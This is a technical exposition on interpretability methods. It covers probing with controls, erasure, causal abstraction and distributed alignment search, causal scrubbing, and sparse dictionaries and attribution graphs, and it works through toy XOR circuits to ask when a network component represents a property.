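In the first line, $f[h](Z)$ is the probability that the decoder $f$ gives to the correct label, so the expression is the lowest loss that any decoder in the family can reach. The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the decoder gets no activations. If the family contains every function, the second line reduces to mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, for example by decrypting a message. A network can therefore achieve something by making a property easy to read, even though the input already determined the property.

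The measure avoids assuming an unlimited decoder, but someone has to choose the family of decoders it allows. To find out what later layers could use, the family should resemble those layers, much as Harding requires the probes in her test to stand in for the downstream system. Linear probes are a reasonable start, because an MLP layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the decoder's data instead of the functions it can compute, and measures what a decoder with certain starting assumptions can learn from a finite sample. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a layer contains beyond that in a baseline, such as the word embeddings.

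### Current practice

ELMo and BERT are now old models, so the scores above are mainly of historical interest, but the controls are still in use. Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for probes in their 2026 survey, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses Xu and colleagues' measure to compare representations.

Researchers have also begun to design controls for shortcuts specific to an experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into a run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label,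 and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above an unsuccessful one. They beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they had detected more than position.

### Information that the network does not use

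None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. Xu and colleagues' measure comes closer than mutual information because it quantifies the information that a certain kind of decoder could use, but the later layers may still not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed this by erasing a property and observing what happened to the model's behaviour. They used iterative null-space projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). For a property with two values, it trains a linear classifier with a weight vector $w$ and removes the part of each activation that lies along it:

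$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

That classifier can no longer distinguish the two values, but another may be able to, using a different direction. The method therefore trains a new classifier on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied it to the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with 94% accuracy before the intervention. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

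| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The result for parts of speech is fairly clear, because erasing them did much more damage than random removal. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because erasing them removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, which leaves little of anything. A probe could decode the starts of phrases well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, yet erasing them did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers had already used this information. But in these tests the input included the word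 the model had to predict. When they hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did.

Harding requires that an ablation leave the rest of the vector unchanged, which is especially hard when the erased property correlates with others that the model needs. Elazar and colleagues give the example of syntactic function, which correlates with a word's position in the sentence. They tried to control for this by giving the model the true value of the erased property and retraining the layers after the intervention. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the erasure had evidently removed something else. They acknowledge that even full recovery doesn't rule out such a loss, because retraining may compensate for it.

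*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later erased gender from word vectors with one well-chosen projection. This kept linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as the repeated projections did, and it disturbed the relations between other words less. The paper also found that most of the repeated method's effects appeared after linear classifiers had already stopped working, which suggests that the later projections removed something other than the target. But when two properties are correlated, even a single perfect projection can mislead, as the XOR circuits show.

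### Probing the XOR circuits

Circuit 1 computes XOR from p (a OR b) and q (a AND b), while Circuit 2 computes it from r (only a is on) and s (only b is on). Suppose a researcher trains probes on each circuit's pair of hidden units, with the four binary inputs equally likely. We can work out the best possible accuracy by hand because there are so few states.

| Property | Best probe on p and q | Best probe on r and s | Always guessing the commoner value |
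|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| a OR b | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| a AND b | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Only a is on | 75% | 100% | 75% |

A linear probe for XOR succeeds on both circuits, by checking whether p − q or r + s is above one half. For OR, the probe on Circuit 1 can read p. In Circuit 2, r and s are both 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where OR has different values. No probe, however powerful, can get both right, so the best accuracy is 75%, the same as always answering 1, even though r and s carry some information about OR. When either is on, OR is certainly 1. The mutual information is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.81 for Circuit 1.

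So probes for OR, AND or "only a" reveal a difference in route here, because the two hidden layers discard different information about the input. A transformer's residual stream, however, need not discard any. If we copy a and b forward alongside the hidden units, a linear probe can compute OR in both circuits by checking whether a + b is above one half. It scores 100% on Circuit 2 even though no unit there computes OR. Probes for AND and "only a" also reach 100% on both circuits.

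Restricting the decoder does not recover the difference between the circuits. A linear probe (one that outputs probabilities, as above) gets no usable information about XOR from a and b alone, although they determine it completely. Either pair of hidden units raises this to one bit, so the measure correctly shows that both circuits have computed XOR. The copied inputs already provide all the usable information about OR, so conditional probing with a and b as the baseline would find that the hidden units add none in either circuit.

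Description length might differ slightly between the circuits, since the probe needs only one weight in Circuit 1 (on p) and at least two in Circuit 2. A researcher could also exclude the copies and probe only what the layer adds. This works in the example, but in a trained network the layer's own contribution may include copies of earlier information.

Erasure is misleading in Circuit 2. With the copies in place, the hidden state is the list (r, s, a, b). The difference between its average when OR is 1 and its average when OR is 0 points along (1, 1, 2, 2). Projecting out this direction prevents any linear probe from recovering OR, but it also changes r and s. For the input (1, 0), the state (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.7, −0.3, 0.4, −0.6), so r + s falls from 1 to 0.4, and it falls by the same amount for (0, 1). The output unit turns on only when r + s reaches 1, so it stays off for every input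 and is wrong half the time. If someone saw that a probe could decode OR perfectly and that erasing OR broke the circuit, they would wrongly conclude that Circuit 2 computes XOR by way of OR.

A better erasure method would not fix this, because any method that removes every linear trace of OR has to change the sum r + s, which tracks XOR exactly. XOR and OR agree on three of the four inputs, so that sum is also correlated with OR. The problem of correlated properties therefore arises even in a circuit with two hidden units and no noise.

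The two output units agree on all four inputs, so a probe for any property, with any control, gets the same score on both. Decoding can tell two networks apart when one has lost information that the other keeps, or has made a property easier to decode. But when two components carry the same values, or the network keeps its inputs available throughout, a probe for an intermediate step can succeed even if the network never took that step.

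## The view that content is a causal role in an algorithm

On a role theory, a component represents OR only if it does the job that OR does in some algorithm the network carries out. Reading OR from Circuit 2's copied inputs with a probe is therefore not enough to show that any component there represents OR. Interpretability researchers have turned this idea into a test called causal abstraction, in which they write down an algorithm, change a component of the network, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory behind this test as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

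### Algorithms as causal graphs

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each mechanism computes one variable from the values of other variables, called its parents. The model can be drawn as a graph with arrows from parents to children. The algorithm in Circuit 1 has five variables. The inputs a and b are the parents of p, computed by OR, and of q, computed by AND. The output has p and q as parents, and its mechanism is "p and not q". An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value. For example, the inputs (0, 0) normally give an output of 0, but if we set p to 1, the output is 1.

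A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables. To compare it with an algorithm, researchers need an alignment. This assigns a group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables, together with a function $\tau$ that translates patterns of activation into values of the variable. The algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ under that alignment if

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

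for every input $x$ and every intervention that the alignment can translate. On the left, we set the activations $I$ to the values $i$, run the network and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. The order must make no difference.

Researchers can't try every value of an activation, and most values never occur anyway. They usually take values from real inputs, by means of interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input and record the component's value. Then they run it on a base input, but with the recorded value in place of the component's own. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree:

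$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^2} \sum_{b \in D} \sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\tau\big(N_{C \leftarrow C(s)}(b)\big) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $C(s)$ is the value of the component on the source, and $V(s)$ is the value of the variable we aligned with it. The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If we swap $k$ variables at once, each can have its own source, which gives $|D|^{k+1}$ combinations of base and sources.

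Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how much the score depends on the alignment. The network computes AND from two binary inputs, using the hidden units

$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The algorithm stores each input in a separate variable and then computes their AND. Suppose we align the first variable with $h_1$, and use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The swap changes the algorithm's first variable from 0 to 1, so its output becomes "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". The network and the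 algorithm agree on the other 15 combinations of base and source, so the IIA for this variable is 15/16, or about 0.94.

The two hidden units, however, are the inputs rotated by 20°. If we rotate them back, the first coordinate equals $x_1$ and the second equals $x_2$, and every swap has the predicted effect. The algorithm therefore describes the network correctly, and the first alignment failed because it matched each variable to a single neuron.

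### Learning the rotation

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. Let $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source. DAS multiplies both by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the activation space without changing lengths or angles. It then takes some of the rotated coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back:

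$$h' = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R\, h(b) + P_1 R\, h(s)\big)$$

$P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable, and $P_0$ keeps all the others. The network continues from $h'$ to an output, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring that output closer to the one the algorithm gives under the same swap. The network's own weights stay fixed, so training changes only the choice of directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) generalizes this method by replacing the rotation with any learnable, invertible function.

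Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on small networks that judged whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The sequences (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, because both pairs match or neither does, and (A, B, C, C) counts as false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotation gave this algorithm an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.73 for the best alignment with groups of neurons. Another algorithm stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. It also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55. Swap experiments can therefore provide evidence for one algorithm over another even when the two always give the same answers.

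Their other experiment used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A subspace in the ninth layer behaved like a variable for "the first word entails the second", with an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then used a second rotation to split the subspace almost perfectly into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently held the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. In the network that compared pairs, the same check could not split "the first pair matches" into the identities of the objects.

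Both components represent a relation if the swap test is the only criterion. But the small network had already computed its relation, while BERT had only collected the information needed to compute it. The researchers found this difference in route by testing a more detailed hypothesis about the component's internal structure.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model that is now several generations old. Alpaca was 85% accurate at saying whether a price lay between two given amounts. They compared four algorithms that would each solve this task perfectly.

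| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results clearly favour the two algorithms that check the bounds. The two are compatible, because the first leaves the upper bound to the output step. The first scores higher despite naming fewer steps, so a high IIA doesn't show that a hypothesis is detailed. Wu and colleagues caution that a low score doesn't prove that a variable is absent, because DAS may miss variables that the network stores in a highly non-linear way. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out other correct algorithms.

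A search over rotations can also find structure that arose by chance. When Wu and colleagues ran their method on a model of similar size with random weights, IIA reached 69% for some activations, compared with 66% for always guessing the most common label. The score fell to zero when they applied the alignment to changed inputs or instructions. Alpaca's alignment, by contrast, worked as well for a new pair of bounds as for the training pair, with an IIA of about 95%. This transfer is probably better evidence than the original score.

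### Content as the variable a component realises

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a theory of content on these tests. They say that a system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe the system's variables with a one-to-one function, such as a rotation, and then group them so that the algorithm is an abstraction of the result. They assume that the algorithm's inputs and outputs already have contents. An intermediate variable then gets its content from its causal role between them, and the component that realises the variable inherits this content.

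Their example is a child who solves the task when the first pair is two shapes and the second is two faces. Suppose the child uses the natural algorithm. Some state in the child's brain then realises the variable for the second pair, and its content is something like "those two faces have the same expression". They argue that this state meets Harding's three conditions. It carries information, because in normal operation it varies with whether the expressions match. The child uses this information, because the answer depends on the state. The state can also misrepresent the faces. If both faces smile but something forces the state into the value for "different", the child will give the wrong answer, as long as the comparison of the shapes was right.

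Misrepresentation is harder to establish when nobody has interfered with the network. Suppose a component treats one mismatched pair as a match, and the network gets the answer wrong as a result. We can't conclude from this that the component misrepresents the pair, because we could write another algorithm whose variable means "the pair matches, or it is this particular pair". That algorithm describes the network exactly, and according to it the component made no mistake.

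This is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem, and IIA makes it worse because the odd algorithm scores higher. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that we can speak of error only if we have a reason to prefer a less accurate algorithm. One possible reason is that the algorithm is simpler and so more useful for prediction. Another is that a larger system tends to correct the wrong answer.

Surprisingly, the theory also implies that a circuit can implement an algorithm without having a unit for each step. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the same task with two intermediate units. One checks whether the first pair matches, but the output doesn't depend on it. The other computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No unit checks whether the second pair matches, but the two units agree exactly when it does, so "the two units agree" can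 serve as the missing variable. With this redescription, the circuit implements the natural algorithm.

A researcher may have to rewrite what the second unit computes in order to change one redescribed variable without changing the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard still count this as an implementation, because it gives the researcher all the control that the algorithm specifies, but they doubt that the algorithm would explain the circuit well. If a child really compares each pair and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can predict that the child will also manage the task with arrows. Such a prediction is much less reliable if the algorithm's variables don't correspond to anything the system itself uses.

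They therefore distinguish implementation, which is easy to achieve, from good explanation, which requires more natural redescriptions. Some limit on redescriptions is necessary, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted redescriptions would let any network implement any algorithm.

### Swapping values in the XOR circuits

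We can apply the swap test by hand to Circuit 1 and Circuit 2. Circuit 2 outputs "r or s", where r means "only a is on" and s means "only b is on". The base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1). Both circuits output 0 for each of these inputs.

| Circuit | Value taken from the source | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output unit | p = 0, q = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | p | p = 1, q = 0 | 1 |
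| 1 | q | p = 0, q = 1 | 0 |
| 1 | p and q | p = 1, q = 1 | 0 |
| 2 | output unit | r = 0, s = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | r, s or both | r = 0, s = 0 | 0 |

Swapping p makes Circuit 1 produce an output that neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) would give. Swapping r or s doesn't change Circuit 2's output, because r and s are both 0 for both inputs.

The hypothesis determines which of these swaps a researcher tries, and the test separates the two routes only when the hypothesis names intermediate steps. The hypothesis "this circuit computes XOR" has only one variable, which is aligned with the output unit. The two circuits' output units have the same values on all four inputs, so IIA is 1 for both. If the hypothesis is instead "this circuit computes OR and AND and combines them", IIA is 1 for Circuit 1 when OR is aligned with p and AND with q. For Circuit 2, aligning OR with the whole hidden layer gives an IIA of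 0.69, because only 11 of the 16 swaps have the predicted result.

Naming the steps is not always enough. If Circuit 2 also carries copies of a and b, its hidden state is (r, s, a, b), and a rotation can produce these two coordinates:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + s + a + b), \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - r - s)$$

On binary inputs, $u$ equals a OR b, and $v$ equals a AND b. Since $r + s = u - v$, the output unit switches on when $u - v$ reaches 1, which is the same rule Circuit 1 uses to combine p and q. Every swap of $u$, $v$ or both therefore has the effect that Circuit 1's algorithm predicts. That algorithm's IIA on Circuit 2 is 1, although no unit in Circuit 2 computes OR or AND.

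In the swap with base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), for example, taking $u$ from the source sets r, s and both copies to 0.5, so r + s reaches 1 and the output switches on. The rotation uses the difference between the copies, which the output unit never reads, to push r and s to values they never take in normal operation. We could detect the problem by checking for such values, or by swapping only the units that the output reads. But the alignment is perfect by the standard measure, and it uses only a rotation, which is linear. So limiting the redescriptions to linear ones does not guarantee that the network carries out the algorithm's steps.

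### Causal scrubbing

Another test uses changes that should not affect the network's behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis is a small graph. Each node corresponds to part of the network and specifies which property of the input matters there. Suppose that, according to the hypothesis, one part computes only whether the first number is at least 3. If the first number is 5, we should be able to give that part an input that starts with 8 instead without changing anything. Causal scrubbing works back from the output, making all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and randomly resampling every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the network then performs worse, the hypothesis has failed.

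Suppose we falsely claim that r computes OR and s computes AND in Circuit 2 (without copies). Under this claim, for the input (1, 0), we can replace r with its value on any input where OR is 1, and s with its value on any input where AND is 0. After the replacement, r and s are each on with probability 1/3, so the output is on with probability 5/9 instead of 1. Over all four inputs, the error rate rises from 0 to 7/18, or about 39%. The same claim about p and q in Circuit 1 causes no errors. If we claim only that each circuit computes XOR, both circuits pass.

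In 2023, researchers tested causal scrubbing on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits from left to right, and they tried hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits made no difference, but hypotheses that got more of the order wrong produced larger errors. The researchers also found that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses. One of their graphs computed whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$, and the hypothesis was that it computed whether $x_0 > x_1$. The two comparisons give the same answer for any two positive numbers, though not for 2 and −2. The researchers used only positive numbers, so the hypothesis passed even though it leaves out the reciprocals.

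The researchers accepted a clarification of this result that came up in discussion of the work. Causal scrubbing checks each node only up to its input–output function, so a single node for "sort the list" passes whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. But a hypothesis can divide quicksort into several nodes, one of which might correspond to a part of the network that supposedly holds the elements smaller than the first one. If the network actually uses mergesort, that part will hold something else, such as a sorted half of the list, and replacing it according to the hypothesis will make the network's output worse. The method can therefore distinguish the two algorithms at whatever level of detail the hypothesis describes them.

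The other failure the researchers found, cancellation, is more serious because it lets through hypotheses that get even the input–output behaviour wrong. Suppose a model should compute XOR but always returns its first input, *a*. It is right on (0, 0) and (1, 0) and wrong on the other two inputs, so its error rate is 50%. Now suppose the hypothesis is that the model returns its second input, *b*. Under this hypothesis *a* is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it with a random value. The model is then right half the time on every input, and its average error rate is still 50%. The false hypothesis passes, even though the model ignores *b*, because the improvement on two inputs cancels the loss on the other two.

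Looking at each input separately would reveal the cancellation, as would choosing the replacements that do the most damage among those the hypothesis permits. There is some disagreement over whether this should be the standard test. If a network contains random interference that changes single outputs but not the average, a test on each input will penalise an explanation for leaving out the noise, which may not matter to someone who only wants to explain average performance. But a part that doesn't affect the average on these inputs may matter a great deal on others. The stricter test seems better for telling routes apart, because two routes may well have the same average error.

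Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, show that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some hypotheses that the other rejects. In practice, both judge a hypothesis by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that this never directly checks whether the intermediate steps match. They propose translating the network's activations into the algorithm's terms after every step and comparing them with the algorithm's own values:

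$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $N_{\le i}$ and $A_{\le i}$ are the first $i$ steps of the network and the algorithm, $\alpha_i$ translates activations into the algorithm's values, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. They add a similar condition for each step on its own, and two more that replace steps of the network with steps of the algorithm and check the output. They test whole sequences as well as single steps because small errors can build up.

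If we treat each layer as a step, these conditions reject the OR-and-AND hypothesis for Circuit 2 without copies, because no probe can read OR from r and s on all four inputs. Once we add the copies, a translation can compute OR and AND from them, and all four conditions hold with no errors. Checking the intermediate values directly is a good idea, but it has the same weakness as probes, since $\alpha_i$ is itself a kind of probe.

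### Abstractions that hold only on some inputs

A more recent objection concerns the set of inputs. Suppose a network chooses its verb by copying the number of the nearest noun, and researchers test it only on sentences whose subject and nearest noun agree in number. They hypothesize that the network reads the subject's number, stores it in a component and produces the matching verb. The component's value equals the subject's number on every test sentence, and swapping that value changes the verb as predicted. The hypothesized algorithm is a valid abstraction of the network on these inputs, even though the subject does not influence the verb.

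One reply is that the researchers should attach a condition to their explanation, such as "if the two nouns agree in number". Explanations of typical cases are worth having, and networks often rely on shortcuts that work most of the time. Every method also needs assumptions about the inputs, because for any finite set of tests, someone could build a network that behaves as the algorithm predicts on all of them and differently on one more.

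The critic can accept both points. With the condition attached, the explanation predicts the right verb wherever it applies, but it is still wrong about which noun is the cause, even in those sentences. The mistake is therefore about the network's internal route, and it exists before anyone tries a new sentence.

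## The view that content belongs to learned features

One view is that the parts of a network that carry content are its learned features, rather than neurons or variables that a researcher chose in advance. Researchers have to specify what they are looking for before they can use causal abstraction (an algorithm) or a probe (a labelled property). With a large language model, they often don't know which variables or properties to look for. They can instead train a dictionary to find the features, and work out afterwards what each one is about.

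The main argument for this approach starts from neurons like the one that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it uses overlapping directions, and each neuron contributes to many of them. But only a few of those properties matter at any one word. We may therefore be able to recover the directions the network uses by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

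### Training a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds to $h$, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output. Training minimises

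$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations, so every active feature adds to the loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest feature activations.

An SAE lists what an activation contains, but a circuit also has to show how the features in one layer produce those in the next. This is difficult because the MLP in between applies a nonlinear function to thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but its output $\hat y$ has to match what the MLP computes from $h$:

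$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i$ depends on the text, so researchers can learn something general about a feature from the weights alone. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated which tokens would most directly activate one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, and found "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", all endings of Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, they saw a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

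A model may carry the same feature through many layers, which makes circuits long and repetitive. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature activations in layer $\ell$, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output $y^\ell$ is

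$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

In the penalty, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. Because tanh flattens out, the penalty for a strongly active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with this dictionary and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

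### Labels and their scores

None of these losses rewards features for being understandable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about SAEs. A person or a language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and writing down what they have in common. For features near the output, the tokens that the feature makes more likely are often a better guide than these passages.

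Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied a common automated test of such labels to neurons in a small model they had built so that only eight neurons per layer could be active at a time. They gave a language model the passages on which a neuron was most active and asked it to describe the pattern. The language model then used only its description to sort 20 new passages, 10 on which the neuron was active and 10 on which it was silent. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The small model's neurons scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

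A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only correlates with what the feature responds to. Ameisen and colleagues found such mistakes when they studied addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text. When they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they saw that it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 42 + 33. Ordinary text would seldom include a sum that separates them, so the wrong label could score well. That label also describes an intermediate step in the circuit as its result.

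The score also depends on which activations the testers include. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when it sampled the whole range. This is a practical case of the disjunction problem, because someone has to decide whether a neuron's weaker responses are errors or part of its content.

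### Attribution graphs

To trace a circuit, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a model with a cross-layer transcoder. Their largest dictionary for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token. The resulting replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

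They then corrected the replacement for a given prompt by adding back the reconstruction errors as extra "error nodes" and fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

The attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another in this corrected model. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

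$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path between the two, including paths through the fixed attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning step removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by only about 20%.

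The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing features in that model. In an example that Šekrst and Geld discuss, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included a feature for Texas that led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped this feature for one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so the test was at least partly independent of the replacement model.

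The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit route weakened, the size estimate hardly changed, and the model answered 98.

Across many pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on one feature of ablating the other. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, which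 makes those checks fairly lenient.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some routes out of the graph. When Claude chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had recognised that option as correct.

### Whether the features belong to the model

If features are the network's own units of content, we would expect dictionaries of different sizes to find roughly the same ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them, and features from larger dictionaries seemed to cover fewer of the prompts. A specific feature can also replace a general one on some inputs, so that the general one represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Researchers often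 regroup such features by hand, so the content they report depends partly on the size of the dictionary and partly on their own judgement.

Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting values learned mostly different features. They repeated the test with pairs of transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They counted a feature as shared if the other dictionary had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched its own with cosine similarity above 0.7.

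| Features in the dictionary | Shared between runs | Shared and matching a neuron | Shared features' portion of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Many of the shared features were close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features produced roughly half or more of all feature activations in the late layers. They also mattered in circuits. For example, removing the neuron features that contributed to addition in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

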